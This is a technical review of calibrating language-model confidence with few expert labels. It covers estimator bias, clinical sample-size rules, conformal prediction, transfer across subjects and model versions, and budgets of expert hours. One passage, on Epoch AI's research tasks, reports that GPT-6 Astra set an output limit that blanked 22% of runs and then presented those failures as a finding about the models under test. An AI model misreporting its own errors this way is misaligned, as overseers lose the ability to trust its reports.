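To work out the constants for one case, suppose a model has 80% accuracy in every group and a true calibration error of 5 points, so its squared error is 0.0025.

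| Groups | Labels at which the usual estimate's bias is also 0.0025 | Labels at which the debiased estimate's noise is also 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 640 | about 290 |
| 100 | 6,400 | about 900 |

At these label counts, chance is still as large as the error being measured. A dependable measurement would take several times as many.

The debiased estimator can't detect errors that cancel within a group, and the proof covers only the squared error. For ECE, Kumar and colleagues simulate the bias and subtract it. This worked well in their experiments, but they offer no guarantee.

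Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid groups altogether. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a recalibration map to some of the labels.
2. For each remaining answer, see whether the map raises or lowers the confidence.
3. If the map raises it, record the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. If the map lowers it, record the confidence minus the outcome. Average these numbers, then repeat with other parts of the data held out.

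For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected average is zero whichever way the map moves the confidences. For the overconfident model above, any map that lowers every confidence gives an expected average of 0.10, however much it lowers them. Moving a confidence in the wrong direction lowers the expected average, so it never exceeds the true error. A low result can therefore mean either that the model is well calibrated or that the map failed to move confidences in the right direction. Berta and colleagues also prove that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest setting.

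### What medical researchers require

Medicine has established guidance on this because doctors use predicted risks to choose treatments. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration requires the average prediction to match the overall rate of the outcome.
- Weak calibration also requires that predictions are not too extreme or too timid overall.
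- Moderate calibration requires predictions to match observed rates at every level of risk, which is the usual standard for a language model's confidence.
- Strong calibration requires the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics, which they call utopian.

The test for weak calibration fits a Platt curve to the test data. For a calibrated model, the curve has a slope of 1 and a shift of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues say it is defensible to check only these two numbers when data are scarce. For a full calibration curve, they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test because it sorts patients into artificial groups and gives a p-value that doesn't show the type or size of any miscalibration.

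An older rule is to use at least 100 patients who had the outcome being predicted. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) arrived at this minimum by testing six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset, and recommended 200 or more such patients where possible.

For a language model, the rarer outcome is usually a wrong answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, finding 200 errors takes about 2,000 graded answers. Fitting a simple correction takes around 50 to 100 graded answers, according to earlier sections.

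These rules can still leave the result imprecise. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) ran simulations of a model for diagnosing blood clots. With 461 patients, about 100 of whom had a clot, the 95% interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average. Doubling the number of patients narrowed it only to 0.33.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size for each model instead. Their example predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% do. They set a target precision for each measure and worked out how many patients it would take:

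| What the study estimates | Width of 95% interval | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 |
| Ratio of observed to predicted cases | 0.22 | 423 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |

Learning to rank answers usually takes more labels than setting the level of the confidences, but in this example checking the ranking took fewer labels than checking the level. The comparison depends on the chosen widths, and 0.3 is not a very strict target for the slope. If the shift is 0 and the slope is between 0.85 and 1.15, a prediction of 90% could correspond to a true probability from 87% to 93%. For a prediction of 99%, the range is 98.0% to 99.5%, so the true error rate could be between half and twice the stated rate.

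Riley and colleagues also simulated the calibration curves that studies of different sizes would produce if the covid-19 model were perfectly calibrated:

| Patients | Spread of observed frequencies between simulated studies |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 to 0.4 near the two ends of the scale |
| 233 | 0.20 to 0.25 in most places |
| 466 | 0.15 to 0.20 in most places |
| 949 | 0.05 to 0.15 in most places |
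| 2,137 | 0.05 to 0.10 in most places |

With 100 patients, those with a predicted 90% risk of deteriorating might appear to do so anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time. Going from 949 patients to 2,137 helped much less, and Riley and colleagues doubt that it would justify the extra cost.

They also found that estimating the slope takes more patients when the predictions are bunched together. This is a problem for the confidence that language models state in words, which often stays between 90% and 100%. A developer can estimate the effect before paying for labels, because they can collect the model's confidences without grading its answers.

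### Confidence close to 100%

High-confidence predictions need a separate check, because ECE barely reflects miscalibration there. If a model's confidence is 99.9% and it is right 99% of the time, its ECE is only 0.009, but it makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies.

Suppose someone checks $n$ randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $\epsilon$, the chance of this would be $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

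$$(1-\epsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \epsilon \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred checks without an error support an error rate of at most 1%, and 3,000 support a rate of at most 0.1%, provided the labels are right. A recalibration map fitted to 100 labels can output 99.9% confidence for some answers, but values in that range are mostly extrapolation.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, or 1.6% for 300 checks. A good model can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the rate the test is meant to establish, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without a mistake. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the test needs roughly 1,950 checks and has to allow up to 12 errors.

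Checking calibration takes more labels when only some of them fall in the confidence range that matters. If a tenth of a model's answers have a confidence of 99% or more, a random sample needs about 3,000 labels to include 300 of those answers, and about 30,000 to include 3,000. Grading only high-confidence answers avoids the extra labels, but enough such answers have to exist. If a specialised field has only 2,000 questions, about 200 answers will be in that range, and even if all of them are correct, they only support a claim that the error rate is below about 1.5%.

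Checking calibration for rare outcomes takes many labels in medicine too. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) considered a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which happens to 1.8% of patients. They calculated that precise estimates of the model's calibration and ranking would need 9,835 patients, about 177 of whom would have a valve failure.

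They also give a formula for checking the overall rate. If a fraction $\phi$ of cases have the outcome, estimating the ratio of observed to predicted cases takes

$$N = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi \times \text{SE}^2}$$

cases, where SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. Getting within about 10% of the true ratio takes 385 cases if half of them have the outcome. By the same formula, it takes about 21,000 if 1.8% do.

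### Telling which of two models is better calibrated

Comparing two models can take fewer labels, because the measurement only has to get the order right. Kong and colleagues tested this for their label-free method, which needs a base model that is better calibrated than its post-trained version. They drew random test sets of 10 to 1,000 questions and computed both models' ECE on each. They then looked for the smallest size at which the base model scored better in at least 97.5% of the draws:

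| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Redux | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48 | 49 | 78 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 75 | 126 | 750 |
| Qwen3-8B | 110 | 159 | 197 |

Eight of the nine comparisons needed fewer than 200 labels because the differences in ECE were large. On MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, the two versions of LLaMA had ECEs of 0.02 and 0.25, and 49 labels were enough to tell them apart. The two versions of Qwen had ECEs of 0.03 and 0.13, and needed 159 labels. The ninth comparison, Ministral on CommonsenseQA, needed 750 because the difference was only about 0.03.

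Kong and colleagues could find these sizes only because they already had thousands of labels. Someone with 100 labels has a single pair of ECEs and doesn't know whether the true difference is closer to LLaMA's or to Ministral's. The bias in ECE can also distort a close comparison, because the bias grows with the number of groups in use. A model whose confidences are spread widely can therefore look worse than an equally well-calibrated model whose confidences are close together.

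With long written answers instead of multiple choice, an expert would also have to read two responses to each question.

### A guarantee without calibrated confidence

Conformal prediction can limit errors without showing that the confidences are calibrated. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, use the split version, which sets a threshold on labelled examples that played no part in training the model. To include the right label at least 90% of the time:

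1. Give each of the $n$ examples a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right label.
2. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 minus that score.

With 20 examples, $k$ is 19. If the 19th smallest score is 0.7, the method keeps every label whose predicted probability is at least 30%. When only one label remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person decides.

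The guarantee assumes that the new input and the labelled examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new input's score is then equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 19 is 19/21, or 90.5%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although the method will then hand more cases to people. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 labelled examples, a 99% guarantee needs 99, and a 99.9% guarantee needs 999. With fewer, the method has to keep every possible label.

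Vangala and Navya tested how well this works with few labels, using simple classifiers for news articles in 16 languages and tweets in 14, mostly African. With 20 labels per language, coverage (the share of cases in which the right label was kept) averaged 90.4% across languages and random draws. But the standard deviation across draws was 6 points, falling to about 3 with 100 labels and 2 with 200.

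These figures match the theory closely. Across possible calibration samples, coverage follows a beta distribution, with standard deviations of 6.3, 3.0 and 2.1 points at these sizes. The theory also predicts that about 18% of systems calibrated on 20 labels would have coverage below 85%, compared with under 2% of those calibrated on 200. Someone who deploys a single system relies on one calibration sample, so correct average coverage across many samples is of limited reassurance. Small samples also create more work for staff, because the system passed 17.5% of news articles to people when calibrated on 20 labels per language and 10.9% when calibrated on all the available labels.

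The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. A single threshold for all the news articles gave the promised 90% coverage overall, but 96% for Nigerian Pidgin and 77.5% for Somali. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%. Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 labels per language, or 1,600 to 3,200 for the 16 news languages. For Somali, the separate threshold also raised the share of articles that needed a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

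A further weakness is that the error limit is measured as a share of all inputs, not of the inputs labelled automatically. The tweet classifier was not trained on Oromo. With the shared threshold, it automatically labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets and got only 34% of those right, no better than guessing among three labels. Yet the wrong labels were only about 6% of all Oromo tweets, within the promised limit of 10%.

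The labelled examples also have to resemble the inputs the system will receive. When Vangala and Navya set the thresholds on the official development tweets and tested them on the official test tweets, coverage fell to 87.9% overall and 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic, even with a separate threshold for each language. Mixing the two sets and splitting them at random restored coverage to 90%.

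## Reusing calibration across subjects and model versions

Calibrating confidence on mathematics problems, which software can grade, would save money if the confidence stayed calibrated on legal memos, which a lawyer has to grade. The published tests mostly measure transfer from mathematics to trivia, from one exam to another, or from easy problems to harder ones, and none extends to legal memos. Even in these tests, confidence usually becomes somewhat worse at ranking answers, and its level can be off by 40 percentage points or more.

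### How a change in accuracy breaks calibration

Suppose a confidence signal has only two values, high and low. In both mathematics and law, 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers get the high value. The only difference is that the model gets 80% of the mathematics questions right and 20% of the legal ones.

| Subject | Right overall | Right when the signal is high | Right when the signal is low |
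|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| Law | 20% | 50% | 6% |

The signal ranks answers equally well in both subjects, with an AUROC of 0.80. But calibrating it on mathematics gives confidences of 94% and 50%, which are both 44 points too high in law. If it is calibrated on law instead, both confidences are 44 points too low in mathematics.

A single shift corrects this. The odds of a right answer fall by a factor of 16, from 4 to 1 in mathematics to 1 to 4 in law. Dividing the odds for each reported confidence by 16 turns 94% into 50% and 50% into 6%. This requires estimating only the model's accuracy in law, which 50 graded memos would typically give to within 6 percentage points.

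Ungraded memos could even replace the graded ones if the signal behaved the same way in both subjects, but only graded memos can show whether it does. If it did, the share of answers with a high signal would be $0.2 + 0.6a$, where $a$ is the accuracy, so a share of 32% would imply an accuracy of 20%. But if 60% of the model's wrong answers in law got the high value, the share would be 64%, and the same formula would give an accuracy of 73% when the true accuracy was still 20%.

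### Easy and hard problems in the same subject

Ma and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how difficulty affects reuse, because the subject and the answer format stay the same. They moved recalibration maps between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard, a set of similar problems with larger numbers. The table shows the ECE of the models' answer probabilities with no map, with an isotonic map fitted on the other dataset, and with one fitted on the same dataset.

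| Model | Map moved | Gap in accuracy | No map | Moved map | Map fitted on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K to GSMHard | 47 points | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard to GSM8K | 47 points | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K to GSMHard | 24 points | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard to GSM8K | 24 points | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

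Ma and colleagues describe the transfer as strongly asymmetric, because maps from the easy problems helped on the hard ones, while maps from the hard problems generally hurt on the easy ones. (Temperature scaling gave the same pattern, except that Qwen's ECE on GSM8K fell slightly, from 0.062 to 0.051.) But the transferred maps left errors of similar size in both directions, close to the difference in accuracy between the two sets of problems. The asymmetry comes mostly from how well calibrated the raw confidence already was. On GSMHard it was so poor that a map with an error of 0.41 improved it, while on GSM8K it was good enough that a map with an error of 0.36 made it worse.

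The errors are close to the accuracy gap because the raw confidences hardly vary. With no map, Qwen's ECE is almost exactly its error rate on both datasets, as it would be if every confidence were near 100%. A map fitted to such confidences can do little more than replace them with the model's accuracy on the dataset used for fitting.

### From mathematics to factual questions

A predictor that reads the model's activations has more to go on. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, test one called CoCal, for Companion Confidence Calibration. Several of them also worked on EliCal. CoCal makes use of grades that already exist, because reinforcement learning on mathematics has software check every answer anyway:

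1. Train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for 120 steps. At each step it answers 256 problems eight times each, which makes 245,760 graded answers in all.
2. Save the last-layer activations for each answer, along with its grade.
3. Train a small separate network, the companion, to predict the grade from the activations, going through the answers in the order the model produced them.

The companion never changes the model, so accuracy isn't affected. Ni and colleagues then tested the companion on five sets of factual questions without further training. They compared it with RLCR, which rewards the model for stating its confidence honestly, and with DCPO, a related method that applies its confidence reward only to the words stating the confidence. They also compared it with PostCal, which uses the same network as CoCal but trains it on 245,760 new answers from the finished model.

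| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.884 | 0.725 |
| CoCal, before the answer | 0.124 | 0.268 | 0.785 | 0.650 |
| PostCal | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.876 | 0.651 |
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 0.139 | 0.483 | 0.831 | 0.624 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |

CoCal's ECE hardly changed even though the model's accuracy fell from 64% to 31%, so CoCal's confidence must have fallen too. A version of the companion trained on plain right-or-wrong grades averaged 64% confidence on mathematics. It averaged 43% on the three factual datasets, SQuAD, WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions, where accuracy averaged 41%. RLCR's stated confidence rose slightly, from an average of 60% on mathematics to 62% on factual questions, while that model's accuracy fell from 54%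 to 31%.

Part of CoCal's result may come from its low training targets. The version in the table gives each correct answer a target equal to the share of the eight answers that were correct, and each wrong answer a target of 0. If four of the eight are correct, the average target is 25%, although the accuracy is 50%. Low targets help when the new questions are harder. On SQuAD, this version had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.074 for the version trained on plain grades. On WebQuestions, the dataset the model found easiest, it did slightly worse, at 0.143 against 0.130.

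The comparison with RLCR also makes an ECE of 0.104 look more impressive than it is. Reporting 31% confidence for every factual answer would give an ECE of about 0.12, and a few dozen graded answers would be enough to arrive at the 31%. The mathematics labels might have saved more work on ranking answers, but the ranking got worse. CoCal's AUROC of 0.725 was slightly below that of agreement among ten answers, which needs no labels but takes far more computing.

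The comparison between CoCal and PostCal is the most informative because both use the same network and the same number of graded answers. CoCal's training answers come from every stage of the model's learning and include more mistakes. Ni and colleagues think this variety is why CoCal transfers better. That seems plausible, but variety isn't the only difference, because CoCal trained on its answers in order and PostCal trained on them shuffled.

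### A harder test on SimpleQA

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the same reward as RLCR, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The table also includes the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict whether an answer will be correct. The ECE here is a smoothed version that doesn't depend on groups, and the mathematics scores come from 100 very hard problems.

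| Source of confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.632 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.561 |
| Stated, after training | 0.177 | 0.459 | 0.902 | 0.704 |
| Critic | 0.061 | 0.665 | 0.881 | 0.734 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects and doesn't depend on factual knowledge. This is partly right for how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, since training on mathematics alone raised AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.561 to 0.704. It isn't right for the level of confidence, which was still far too high. The trained model answered only 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.459 means its stated confidence averaged about 50%. Its Brier score was 0.341, worse than the 0.058 it would have scored by reporting 0% every time.

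They also point out that the small model's calibration error is similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.451. But the two models have similar scores for very different reasons. Gemini got 55% of the questions right, so it would have had an error of about 0.45 if it had reported 100% confidence every time.

The critic shows the risk of choosing a signal by its ECE in the original subject. It had by far the lowest ECE on mathematics, but on SimpleQA its ECE was much higher than that of the trained model's stated confidence, although the critic ranked the answers slightly better.

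A small number of labels from the new subject would calibrate the model's confidence there, which the 17,000 mathematics problems couldn't do. If 100 SimpleQA answers were graded, about six would be correct, and using that share as the confidence for every answer would typically be off by 2 or 3 percentage points. Using the same 100 labels to fit a shift to the confidence scores learned from mathematics would preserve their ranking of the answers, but the odds would typically be off by a factor of 1.5.

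### Pooling seven benchmarks to calibrate an agent

Labels are especially expensive for agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as web search. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a predictor on 48 simple statistics of the word probabilities along the way, such as how much they vary within a step and how they change from one step to the next. The predictor is a logistic regression, so it has only 49 parameters. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on others:

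| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if trained on the test benchmark | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The last row shows nearly the same pattern in real data as the example with mathematics and law. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of extremely hard expert questions. The predictor trained on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, ranked the HLE answers exactly as well as one trained on HLE, but its confidence was off by 50 points. Transferring from HLE to MMLU-Pro gave an ECE of 0.690.

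Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on HLE to different patterns of reasoning, since MMLU-Pro is multiple choice and HLE calls for longer, open-ended work. They attribute the success on StrategyQA to its short answers. Differences in the agent's accuracy explain much of this more simply. The Brier score of the predictor trained on HLE is what we would expect if the agent got about 10% of the questions right, and the ECE of 0.690 is possible only if the agent got more than two-thirds of MMLU-Pro right.

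The general agent calibrator is the same kind of predictor, trained on seven benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants that was not used in training. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a predictor trained on GAIA itself. They present this as the best calibration on the benchmark and a promising sign for a universal calibrator.

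I'd put less weight on it, for three reasons of scale.

The 0.024 difference in ECE could easily be chance, because with only 165 tasks in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a measured ECE of about 0.10 if the agent succeeded about half the time. The general calibrator also had a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686) and Brier score (0.245 against 0.233). Reporting 50% for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.25. It took about 3,400 graded attempts at other tasks to get roughly the same results as with at most 132 graded GAIA tasks.

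Pooling benchmarks worked better than using most of them alone, probably because a mixture of easy and hard ones keeps the confidence near the middle. Among the single-benchmark predictors tested on GAIA, the one from GPQA was better calibrated than the one from MMLU-Pro (ECE of 0.134 versus 0.204) but worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.537 versus 0.679).

### Subject, difficulty and format usually change together

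In most of these experiments, difficulty or answer format changed along with the subject, so they can't show whether a change of subject matters in itself. When CoCal moved from mathematics to factual questions, accuracy halved and the form of the answers changed. In the SimpleQA test, accuracy fell from 40% to 6%. Between MMLU-Pro and HLE, both difficulty and format changed. Only the comparison between GSM8K and GSMHard isolates a single factor, difficulty, which was enough on its own to ruin the calibration.

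To isolate the effect of subject, an experiment would need questions from two subjects, in the same format, that the model gets right equally often. Kale's study of confidence before the answer came close, with accuracy between 35% and 65% in every domain. Its results across domains were inconsistent. Kapoor and colleagues' predictors also worked on a new exam, but the predictors had been trained on sixteen datasets, so this was a smaller change than going from mathematics to trivia.

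The evidence so far suggests that a confidence ranking transfers when the same signs accompany mistakes in both subjects, though it usually becomes somewhat less accurate. The level of confidence seems to transfer if accuracy is similar in both subjects, or if confidence falls by the right amount when the questions get harder. CoCal's confidence fell by the right amount while RLCR's did not, and nobody could have known this without graded factual answers.

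### New versions of a model

A new version of a model raises the same problem, because its accuracy and its raw confidence can both change. Ni and colleagues tested small changes by saving Qwen3-8B after 40, 80 and 120 training steps and using the companion from each stage on the other two. ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 and AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893, about as good as with a matching companion. Even grades from only the first ten steps, about 20,000 answers, gave an ECE of 0.090 on the model from step 40. But the versions were very similar, and accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 differed by at most eight points between any two versions.

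Ni and colleagues also transferred the companion to versions of Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO and RLCR. It beat the models' own stated confidence at all three DCPO stages, but for RLCR it did so consistently only at step 40. They suggest that RLCR changes the activations more than DCPO does, because it teaches the model to reason about its own uncertainty.

All of these versions started from the same model. A companion can't be used unchanged with a different model, because its input is activations, whose number and meaning depend on the model. The companion for Qwen3-8B takes 8,192 numbers and the one for Qwen3-14B takes 10,240, so Ni and colleagues had to train a new companion for the larger model.

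A recalibration map fitted to one model can be applied to another, but it may make calibration worse. On GSMHard, Ma and colleagues applied Llama's isotonic map to Qwen and lowered its ECE from 0.298 to 0.113. Applying Qwen's map to Llama also helped. On GSM8K, however, Qwen's isotonic map raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.624, and Qwen's temperature raised it to 0.824. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K is also 0.824, so nearly every answer must have ended up with a confidence close to zero. This probably happened because a temperature of 3.9, which suited Qwen's very concentrated probabilities, spread Llama's across its whole vocabulary.

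How many new labels a new model needs therefore depends on what has changed:

- After a little more training of the same model, a predictor that reads activations can probably stay in use, with a check of its level on fresh answers. At around 70% accuracy, about 40 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap between average confidence and accuracy, and about 165 do so for a 10-point gap.
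- If that check fails, or if the confidence comes from a map or threshold fitted to another model, the level needs refitting. Earlier sections put this at 50 to 100 labels for a simple map, provided they include enough mistakes.
- A model with a different architecture needs a new predictor if the old one read activations. If reference answers exist, the retraining takes computing but little new expert work.

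Expert verdicts on the old model's responses are harder to reuse, but they can still serve as training data for a predictor whose only input is the text of a question and answer. New verdicts can then be used to set the overall level of its predictions.

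## Overseeing work where each correctness label needs an expert

Getting a gold label can take a few seconds of computing or years of waiting, depending on the field. A method that needs 1,000 of them is therefore trivial to apply in some fields and infeasible in others.

### What a check costs in different fields

Correctness labels for machine-checked proofs are among the easiest to get. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program verifies every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question, but only once per statement, however many proofs the model attempts. The number of labels available for calibrating the model's confidence in its proofs is therefore limited mainly by computing power.

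Facts that are already recorded are nearly as easy to check. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a program that picks out a model's chemical claims, looks them up in databases and gives the model the correct value when a claim is wrong. This cut the share of wrong molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. Missed errors limited the gains. The model corrected 80% to 97% of the errors the program flagged, but the program flagged only 19% of the wrong formation energies, compared with 82% of the wrong formulas.

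Research work has no such database. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard, including the strongest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Grading takes so long because a grader has to understand how the experiment worked to catch such an error.

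These tasks also produce few useful labels. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the earlier round had six models and 11 tasks, which makes 66 pieces of work if each model tried each task once. If each label records whether the work is acceptable as it stands, and none of it is, the labels can only support a confidence close to zero. Grading each item on the marking scheme separately gives both passes and failures, since the two leading models met 65% of the items. But items from the same piece of work tend to pass or fail together, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred independent labels.

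Forecasts may take almost no effort to grade, but only once the outcome is known. A forecast about 2031 can't help calibrate a model that will be replaced by 2028. Short-range questions give labels sooner, though good calibration over three months doesn't guarantee good calibration over five years. Many forecasts also depend on the same event, such as an election, so together they provide little more information than a single label.

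### A budget in expert hours

Suppose a law firm uses a model to write memos, and a lawyer needs two hours to decide whether a memo is correct. Each label count from earlier sections then requires twice that many hours of a lawyer's time.

| Job | Labels | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the level of an existing confidence | 50 to 100 | 100 to 200 |
| Support an error rate of at most 1%, if no errors turn up | 300 | 600 |
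| Train a predictor to rank answers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Check the whole calibration curve of a model that is right 90% of the time | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Support an error rate of at most 0.1%, if no errors turn up | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Judge 20 responses to each of 1,000 questions | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Two thousand hours is about one year of one person's work, and 40,000 is about twenty. The last row shows how long EliCal's 1,000 labelled questions would take if there were no reference answers and a lawyer had to judge every response separately.

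That row probably overstates the time, because experts spend much of it understanding the question, which they only have to do once. If the first response takes two hours to judge and each further one takes half an hour, 20 responses take 11.5 hours and the total falls to 11,500 hours. That is still nearly six times as long as judging one response to each question.

### Accepting confident answers and reviewing the rest

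Calibrated confidence saves expert time if the firm accepts memos above some threshold without review. The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If a review takes $c$ hours and catches every error, and an error that gets through does $L$ hours' worth of damage, then accepting a memo with confidence $p$ is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,L < c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If reviewing a memo takes two hours and accepting a wrong one causes 100 hours of damage, the threshold for accepting a memo without review is 98%. If memos with a stated confidence of 98% are right only 90% of the time, accepting one saves two hours but causes an average of 10 hours of damage.

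A firm with a fixed number of review hours needs only a good ranking, because it can review the memos with the lowest confidence scores first and continue until the hours run out.

Suppose the firm produces 10,000 memos a year and can accept 40% of them. That saves 8,000 of the 20,000 hours that full review would take. Training a predictor on 1,000 labels and auditing 300 accepted memos takes 2,600 hours, which the firm recovers after 3,250 memos. A firm that writes 500 memos a year would need more than six years to recover those hours, and its model would have changed several times by then.

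Reviewing the other 6,000 memos also produces 6,000 verdicts with no extra work. But those memos all fall below the threshold, so the firm can't use the verdicts to find errors among the accepted ones. The random audit of accepted memos is therefore the only part of the scheme the firm can't drop.

Rewording the question that asks for a model's confidence can also move answers across the threshold. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence in the same answers, using equivalent questions with different wording. The change in wording moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 80%. Once a firm has set its threshold, it should keep the wording fixed too.

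### What happens when the scores are overconfident

Auto-labelling uses the same accept-or-review rule to build datasets. People label some examples, a classifier learns from them, and the system accepts the classifier's labels when its confidence exceeds a threshold. *Pearls from Pebbles* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested one round of this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using 4,000 labelled images for training and 1,000 for calibration and setting thresholds. The classifier was right only 55% of the time, and the system was supposed to keep errors to 5% of the labels it accepted.

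| Confidence score | Share of images accepted | Errors among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw classifier probabilities | 2.9% | 10% |
| After temperature scaling | 4.9% | 14% |
| Colander | 50% | 3.4% |

With the raw scores, the system accepted almost nothing and still exceeded its error limit. The classifier gave high confidence to both right and wrong answers, so a threshold strict enough to reject the wrong answers also rejected nearly all the right ones. Temperature scaling did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

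The thresholds also rested on very few labels. The method sets a separate threshold for each class, and if 2.9% of images are above the threshold, 1,000 labelled images include about 29 of them, or three per class. The method adds a margin to the observed error rate $z$, but the margin is proportional to $\sqrt{z(1-z)}$, which is zero when the sample contains no errors. If three images are checked and none is wrong, the method therefore treats the error rate as zero, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 63%. This may partly explain why the errors went over the limit.

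Colander, the method that Vishwakarma and colleagues propose, learns a new score for this purpose:

1. Set aside half of the 1,000 labelled images.
2. On that half, train a small network that reads the classifier's last two layers. The training rewards accepting more images and penalises accepting wrong ones.
3. Use the other half to set the thresholds.

The third step matters because the thresholds learned in the second can let through more errors than the limit allows. In this example, Colander accepted 88% of the images the classifier got right and very few of those it got wrong. That ranking is remarkably good for one learned from 500 labels, and a firm shouldn't expect the same from legal memos. But the example shows that a poor ranking can waste far more expert time than a poorly chosen temperature.

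### Mistakes in the gold labels

Experts make mistakes too, and these limit what anyone can learn about very accurate answers. Suppose a model is right on 99% of its most confident answers, and 2% of the gold labels are wrong, equally often in both directions. The measured accuracy will be

$$0.99 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.02 = 97.0\%.$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 30 look wrong, and 20 of those are grading mistakes. More labels of the same quality don't help. The earlier correction for a known grading error rate would recover the true accuracy of 99%, but only if that rate is known very precisely. If the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 98% to 100%.

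A second expert could reread just the 30 apparent errors, which would take 60 hours and remove most of the false alarms. The second expert would not see wrong answers that the first marked as right. If fluent writing led the first expert to miss 30% of the real errors, the final estimate of the error rate would be 0.7% instead of 1%.

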